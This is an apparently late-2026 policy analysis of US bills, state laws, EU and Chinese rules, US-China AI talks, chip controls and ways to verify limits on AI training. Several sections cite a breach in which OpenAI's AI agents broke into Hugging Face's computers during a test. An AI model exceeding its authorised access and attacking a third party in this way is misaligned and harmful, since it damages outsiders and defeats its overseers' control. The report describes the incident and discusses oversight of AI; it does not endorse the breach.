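The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The power could matter a great deal in a crisis, but officials could use it only if they knew about the danger. Until evaluators were inside the companies, officials would depend largely on information from companies and whistleblowers.

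### Why Congress has not passed a bill

Lawmakers discussed AI throughout the summer and autumn but passed no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections.

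That same day, a Republican senator's objection stopped a bill for mandatory safety reviews of AI models. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The blocked bill's sponsor, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time.

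Warner's bill failed under a quick procedure that one senator's objection can block, so the episode is poor evidence of how the full Senate would vote. To overcome an objection, supporters need time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader controls, and normally 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Trump and six companies signed the Accord, which is voluntary, on the day the bill failed.

Companies have tried to shape the legislation too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

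Amodei published his much stricter principles about six weeks after the leak. Anthropic may have changed its position, or it may have thought in October that only a weak bill could pass. What its lobbyists support when Congress negotiates a final text will be better evidence of what the company wants than either document.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. All three proposals have Democratic sponsors, so committees are likely to give them more attention. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to lead it. In October she set out six principles for governing frontier AI, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in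 AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she wanted the federal government to have a role in testing.

The three bills are very unlikely to pass before January. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a month after Schiff introduced his bill, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their proposals. They would lose little, since none of the three had come close to a final vote, and they could merge the bills when they reintroduce them.

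After January, a Democratic majority could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, the bill would still need Republican votes to reach 60. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined her revised bill.

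Public opinion might persuade more Republicans to support limits. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. They also note that Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. But companies and their allies are expected to spend far more on the 2028 elections than they did in 2026. Politicians may also support safeguards without supporting any limit on pace.

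### What the president might sign

Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Yet his administration did intervene that month, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach to releases into law.

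The White House's "Super Intelligence Force" has also added a deadline to one part of the Accord, telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. No statute backs the deadline, so it presumably depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the president. But companies that meet it will have less reason to oppose a law requiring the same thing.

A law requiring outside audits therefore looks considerably more likely than one limiting the pace of AI development. The six companies that signed the Accord have already accepted audits in principle, and Trump could present the law as a version of his own policy. A licensing law falls somewhere between the two in likelihood. Trump might like the power to approve models but dislike a statute restricting how he used it, and Congress would have to guard against an administration that punished companies for political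 reasons, as Amodei has warned.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Preemption is a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same matter. Supporters want one national standard because a developer sells the same model in every state, and conflicting rules would add expense without making the model safer. Opponents fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones, or block them without replacing them.

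The Senate rejected the broadest proposal to block state AI laws in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so these laws remained in force unless a judge struck them down.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise, the Great American AI Act. It would have combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of some state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said it did too little about advanced AI's dangers. The FRONTIER Act's original sponsors also wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, and the draft under negotiation in the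 Senate in September would have overridden state AI laws.

Two days after Stan's report on that draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards written by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits and "a strong floor" that left states free to go further. The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

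None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

Dropping preemption protects state laws but may lose the bills votes. Preemption was the main thing that companies and many Republicans stood to gain from a federal law, and without it some of them will prefer no law. In exchange for votes, supporters could offer to override only state rules that directly conflict with federal ones. Accepting a broad override to pass a bill like the FRONTIER Act would be a bad trade, because states would lose the power to set limits on frontier AI without the federal government setting any.

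### Who pays when a model causes harm

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which the victim was not the developer's customer. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to prove when the company holds the evidence and few accepted standards of care exist. The September Senate draft would have put a duty of care into law but left open what reasonable care requires.

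David Sacks objected that a government approval process would replace product liability. American law partly supports him. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state lawsuits claiming that the device was unsafe. But it did so because Congress had written a preemption clause into the medical device law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug's federally approved warning label because Congress had written no such clause for prescription drugs.

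Congress can therefore adopt both licensing and liability if it drafts the law carefully. Amodei wants both, and the SAFE AI Act combines government tests with a right to sue. The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to go beyond the regulator's minimum. A company that expected to pay damages for its models' behaviour might test them for longer before letting them run unsupervised, although liability does not directly set the pace of development.

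### What the states already require

California's SB 53 already binds frontier developers, mostly by making them disclose information. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of frontier models, which gives officials some information about models the public cannot buy.

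New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared in Congress.

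Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials block a model or limit how quickly companies improve one. Legislators in both states had tried to go further, but their governors were more willing to accept disclosure requirements than restrictions. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar bar on dangerous releases in the RAISE Act, but the changes Hochul negotiated removed it.

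The state laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic used fewer to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The company has to follow SB 53 if it has trained any model above that threshold, but its duty to report on each new frontier model may not cover models below it. A federal law that used the same threshold would have the same gap. From January 2027, a California department must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year.

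California may try again to restrict AI development directly. On December 7, state lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so a moratorium there could affect much of American frontier AI development even if Congress did nothing. But companies could move some research elsewhere, and they would certainly sue. The bills are at an early stage, and the fate of SB 1047 gives reason to doubt they will become law unchanged.

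### The European Union and Britain

The European Union already has powers over release that American lawmakers are only proposing. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Every developer covered by these rules must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, have further duties:

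- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other security threats

A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which can be before training ends. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so it probably covers many frontier models that SB 53 does not.

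The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have the developer withdraw it. But the law largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could use an unreleased model to automate AI research in California without European permission. It could also sell a model elsewhere before offering it in Europe. The EU can therefore make frontier development more visible and delay its own citizens' access to a model, but it has little direct control over the pace of American research.

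Britain, which is due to hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, has proposed a compact on AI for the group's members. The G20 includes the United States and China, and because it works by consensus, both governments would have to accept the wording. Its declarations are not legally binding, so any limit in the compact would bind companies only where a national legislature had put it into law.

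## Whether China would slow down too

American laws and agreements between American companies would not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which build some of China's strongest models. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Their governments have begun discussing the dangers of AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. The size of the American lead determines how long the United States could slow down alone. A joint slowdown would depend on each government being able to check what the other was doing.

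### What the two governments have agreed

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that China gave no date for it and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

Both governments put the dialogue in writing when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its passage on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of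 Foreign Affairs, lists the same two measures.

The two governments published separate texts, which differ slightly. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI".

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, officials could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the working groups it created.

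On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and the accounts of that meeting overlap less than the September texts do.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
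|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Written: a dialogue and an incident channel | Written: the same two measures |
| Shenzhen, November | Spoken: "minimum guardrails" (Trump) and human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) | Written: Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
| Limit on the pace of AI | None | None |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is the source for Trump's phrase and adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent described the military understanding on television the next day, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

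The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. Voice of America reported in November that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding would go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns who launches an attack, so it would not affect how quickly companies train new models.

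*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What China's government, researchers and companies want

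Within two days of Amodei's September essay, Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reported. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

Amodei had also warned in that essay that everyone, not only Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Beijing was therefore responding to a plan that combined slower development with keeping China behind. Its answer is strong evidence that China would reject pacing on those terms, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a limit that applied equally to both countries. Two weeks later, after the Washington summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with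 US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

China's own proposals deal mostly with who may develop, use and govern AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said AI should remain under human control, but also objected to exclusive blocs and technological barriers that hold other countries back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and an accompanying action plan called for common standards, open-source development and help for poorer countries. Neither proposal included a limit on AI capabilities. One would expect this from a government that thinks it is behind and that its rival wants to keep it behind.

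Chinese officials have nevertheless acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, which worries Amodei most. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

Some prominent Chinese scientists want firm limits on AI. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement in Beijing along with Western researchers. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their proposal is similar to Amodei's ban on full recursive self-improvement, but came two and a half years earlier. Yao and Zhang also signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support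 for building it.

After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) argued that the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI were promising. The idea of limits has respectable supporters among Chinese scholars, but they do not decide policy.

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed the Seoul commitments alongside the American companies in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and no Chinese developer appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's.

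### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the lead use different methods, and some measure models while others measure computing power.

| Source | Method | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, June 2026 | Personal judgement | 6 to 9 months |
| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | Personal judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Time until a Chinese model matched the best American benchmark score | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
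| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Count of known AI supercomputers | 75% of the world's capacity against China's 15% |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Comparison of two very large data centres | About 14 times the capacity |

Epoch AI, a research group, used its Capabilities Index for the January estimate. The index shows how the lead has varied, but it compares only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed stronger, unreleased models, and Chinese companies may have some too. A developer can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

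*Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public reports on about 500 machines, which Pilz and colleagues thought made up only 10% to 20% of the world's total. A country that hides its machines would therefore look weaker than it is. Epoch's narrower comparison in November, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

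America's lead over China looks much longer in computing power than in models. If Horinger's capacity grew by 180% a year, the rate that ronbodkin's forecast assumes for AI companies, it would take about two and a half years to reach the present size of Colossus 2, yet Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months. Two data centres can't represent two countries, but the difference suggests that Chinese developers have other ways to keep up. They may use their chips more efficiently, rent chips abroad or learn from American models. If the United States could block the last two, the gap between models might widen towards the gap between data centres.

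### How long the United States could slow down alone

Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, far longer than the American lead. Some of the milder proposals would cause delays shorter than that lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which is 46% of a nine-month lead or 69% of a six-month one. Anthropic's 14-day wait, extended to every American company, would use up 13% to 20% of the lead. But Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power for research would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which is longer than Sacks's highest estimate of the lead.

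These percentages assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed while American developers wait. But a developer that learns from the leader's products will slow down somewhat when the leader does. The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese companies mostly learn from American products, and about right if they do most of their own research.

A lead measured in months also depends on how fast developers are improving their models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a developer seven points behind was about six months behind. If that developer doubles its pace, it can cover those seven points in three months. But if AI speeds up research only in companies with many chips, the American lead could grow. Nobody can tell from today's lead how many months ahead the United States will be when models become most dangerous, which is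 when the AI Futures Project thinks a delay would be most useful.

### What export controls add, and what they may cost

Export controls can lengthen the American lead and so give the United States more room to slow down, which is why Amodei relies on them. In a footnote to his November essay, he applauded the incident channel with China, but he wants any safety cooperation to leave the controls in place.

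Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid some controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If other Chinese developers were slowed as much, the rule would lengthen the American lead by more than Anthropic's six-week delay shortened it. But Moonshot has an interest in describing the controls as harmful, and the rule will probably not end its access completely.

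Members of Congress want to go further. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that they were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and looking for Trump's approval. Several earlier proposals give an idea of the choices:

- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to computing power rented over the internet.
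- The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, as it can block arms sales.

Controls may also give China less reason to cooperate. A Chinese leader who believes the United States will use a joint slowdown to extend its advantage has little to gain from one. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* concluded in the spring that Beijing hoped to forestall new American controls. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the fragile improvement in relations.

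Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety at that meeting. So controls do not prevent talks, at least not immediately, but China gives up very little by talking. A better test would be whether Chinese negotiators demanded chips in return for accepting a real limit. They probably would, and Amodei's plan rules out offering chips, which might interest them most.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese customers had ordered few because the country was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. But according to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial customer traffic for one of its models. Running a model for customers is easier than training one at the frontier,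 so both statements could be true. Once China can make enough good chips, the controls will lose much of their effect and the United States will know less about how many chips China has.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce them. Companies often distill their own models, for example to make a small, fast version of a large one.

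On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several.

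If the American official is right, the United States could slow down for longer than the estimated lead suggests without being overtaken. A company that depends on copying can approach the best American model but will struggle to pass it, so Chinese progress should slow when American progress does. Officials who stress distillation therefore have less reason to fear that China would race ahead during a pause. That fear is better founded if distillation is only one factor among several.

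A hold on releases, like the one Anthropic announced in November, makes distillation harder because competitors cannot query the model. Holding a model back would gain the United States more time than selling it and then trying to catch customers who copy it. But Chinese developers could still learn from published research, and anyone who stole the weights would not need to distil the model.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

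In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

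According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Like most American chip rules, the draft governs exports and does not slow research at home. It would, however, give Chinese officials a record of which companies hold the most sensitive technology, which a government needs before it can enforce any limit. If China used the licences to keep its best open-weight models in the country, it would also ease the enforcement problem that such models create.

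### How one country could check the other

Governments would find it much easier to verify a limit on the size of training runs than a waiting period, because training runs use chips and electricity, which leave physical traces. To verify a waiting period, inspectors would have to know what each country's researchers were asking their models to do.

Inspectors would first have to count the chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, so inspectors could compare factory records with the chips each country declares. Chips already in circulation are harder to count. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. American officials would therefore have no exact figure to compare with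 a Chinese declaration.

Timing a chip's replies could also help prove where it is. A trusted computer nearby sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the computer times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. This would show roughly where a chip was, though not what it was doing. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, but Chinese regulators would probably distrust it. In July 2025 they summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chips.

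Satellites can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. How small a data centre inspectors must be able to find depends on the limit they enforce. Suppose each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
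|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A government could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations mainly by watching sites that use as much electricity as a small city. To enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, it would have to find clusters that fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Favaro and Clark's warning that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo therefore applies much more to small runs than to large ones. But as algorithms improve, dangerous runs will need fewer chips, so inspectors will have to look for smaller sites.

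Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips in a declared data centre were computing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full record of its training runs, including the data and code.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
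4. They repeat short stretches of the recorded training and check that the results match.

Random sampling works well when a violation involves many chips. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who sampled 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the method requires chips that nobody can tamper with, and the records contain secrets that neither country would want to show the other. Sampling also works better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, which companies can spread more easily across several sites.

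Governments already have some of the tools to verify an agreement on AI development. They have satellites, sales records and intelligence agencies, and they know how to inspect buildings and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the best technical solutions did not yet exist, but that physical access to data centres could often be used instead.

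*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Separate devices might suit the United States and China best, because the two countries could design them together instead of trusting Nvidia or Huawei. However, many of the technologies had not been built or thoroughly tested when the report appeared.

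So inspectors could probably verify a rough limit on very large training runs soon, if both governments admit them. Verifying a waiting period or a perplexity limit would require much more access, and the technology to protect secrets during such inspections isn't ready. The political obstacle may be larger. Lifland wants negotiations to begin during an American pause, but neither government has publicly offered the other access to even one data centre.

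### How far the comparison with nuclear treaties holds

People often compare the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any weapons. The first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came nine years later, and a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles came in 1987. If AI diplomacy moved at that speed, the first limit would come in 2035. In ronbodkin's two forecasts, AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks arrives in 2027 or 2029.

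Rivals who deeply distrust each other can still accept intrusive checks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed, but AI training would be harder to check, because a data centre can serve hospitals in the morning and train a model in the afternoon without looking any different.

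Inspections can also miss what a country does not declare. Iraq pursued a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI inspectors could miss a hidden data centre in the same way, but they would have an extra way to notice that some chips were missing, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

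The reward for cheating may be larger with AI than with nuclear weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, so hiding 50 missiles would not have changed the balance much. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, one successful secret project could outweigh all the benefits of the agreement. Each government would then want nearly perfect checks, which are also the most intrusive. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that many deals fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal too much about a country's defences. With AI, inspections could reveal commercial secrets as well.

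The comparison is weaker if superintelligence is far off or would give no lasting advantage, because small violations would then matter less. It is also weaker if both governments believe that neither could control such a system. Each would then expect cheating to endanger itself too, as in the assurance game, and would have a reason to comply even if inspections were imperfect. Xi and Trump have both endorsed human control in general terms, but neither has said that winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it.

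Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, discussed nuclear arms in their first three-way meeting. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) said the meeting could be a turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op". In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

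The 1963 nuclear test ban, the quickest success of that period, may be the most useful precedent. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. American, British and Soviet negotiators had argued for years about inspections, but they completed the ban in less than two weeks that July by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An early AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest data centres and leave out anything that satellites can't detect. Anyone who wanted to keep going would then have more reason to use smaller clusters, just as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and continued them into the 1990s.

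## How far expert opinion has moved

Since the summer of 2026, several company leaders have argued more firmly that frontier AI should slow down. There is much less evidence that experts have changed their minds about whether it could be slowed or whether it will be. A person can think AI should slow down while doubting that anyone could slow it and expecting companies to race on.

### Amodei before and after the summer

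In a 2025 interview, Amodei said he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing AI and thought a pause was "just not possible". He said that America's adversaries would keep building the technology, and that many trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him for proposing much less than a pause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on January 26, 2026, he wrote that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

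Even then he saw a path to slowing AI through "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treated this as a feeble answer to a danger that might kill everyone. His September plan still depends on chip controls and a lead over China, so his tone has changed more than his reasoning.

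In June, Amodei was still pessimistic about politics and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. By the end of November, he was asking Congress for a speed limit and had delayed one of Anthropic's models. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei has therefore changed his view considerably on whether AI should slow down, but hardly at all on whether it should stop. It is harder to tell whether he now thinks a slowdown is more achievable. The obstacles he named in 2025 remain, since China has not agreed to slow down and investors have put even more money into AI.

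He attributes the change to what AI can now do. His theory of how Anthropic can help "remains the same today", he wrote in November, "but now everything is happening faster". In September he also cited the Hugging Face breach. He proposed or adopted several of the new measures himself, so they are better seen as results of his change of view than as causes of it. The change also fits Anthropic's March 2023 statement that if AI safety proved very hard, it might work towards halting AI progress in the meantime.

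### Altman and other company leaders

Altman wrote in February 2023 that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He sounded less open to restrictions in May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be "disastrous".

After the Hugging Face breach, Altman called it the first security incident he had felt viscerally and said it might require pacing, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reported in September that he thought regulations and standards were "not at a place" to keep advancing AI. In November he proposed that every frontier lab commit to a shared limit. He has in effect returned to an idea he held in 2023, partly, he says, because of an accident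 in his own company's tests. It is unclear whether he has also changed his mind about government approval, because OpenAI's November proposals rely mainly on promises between developers.

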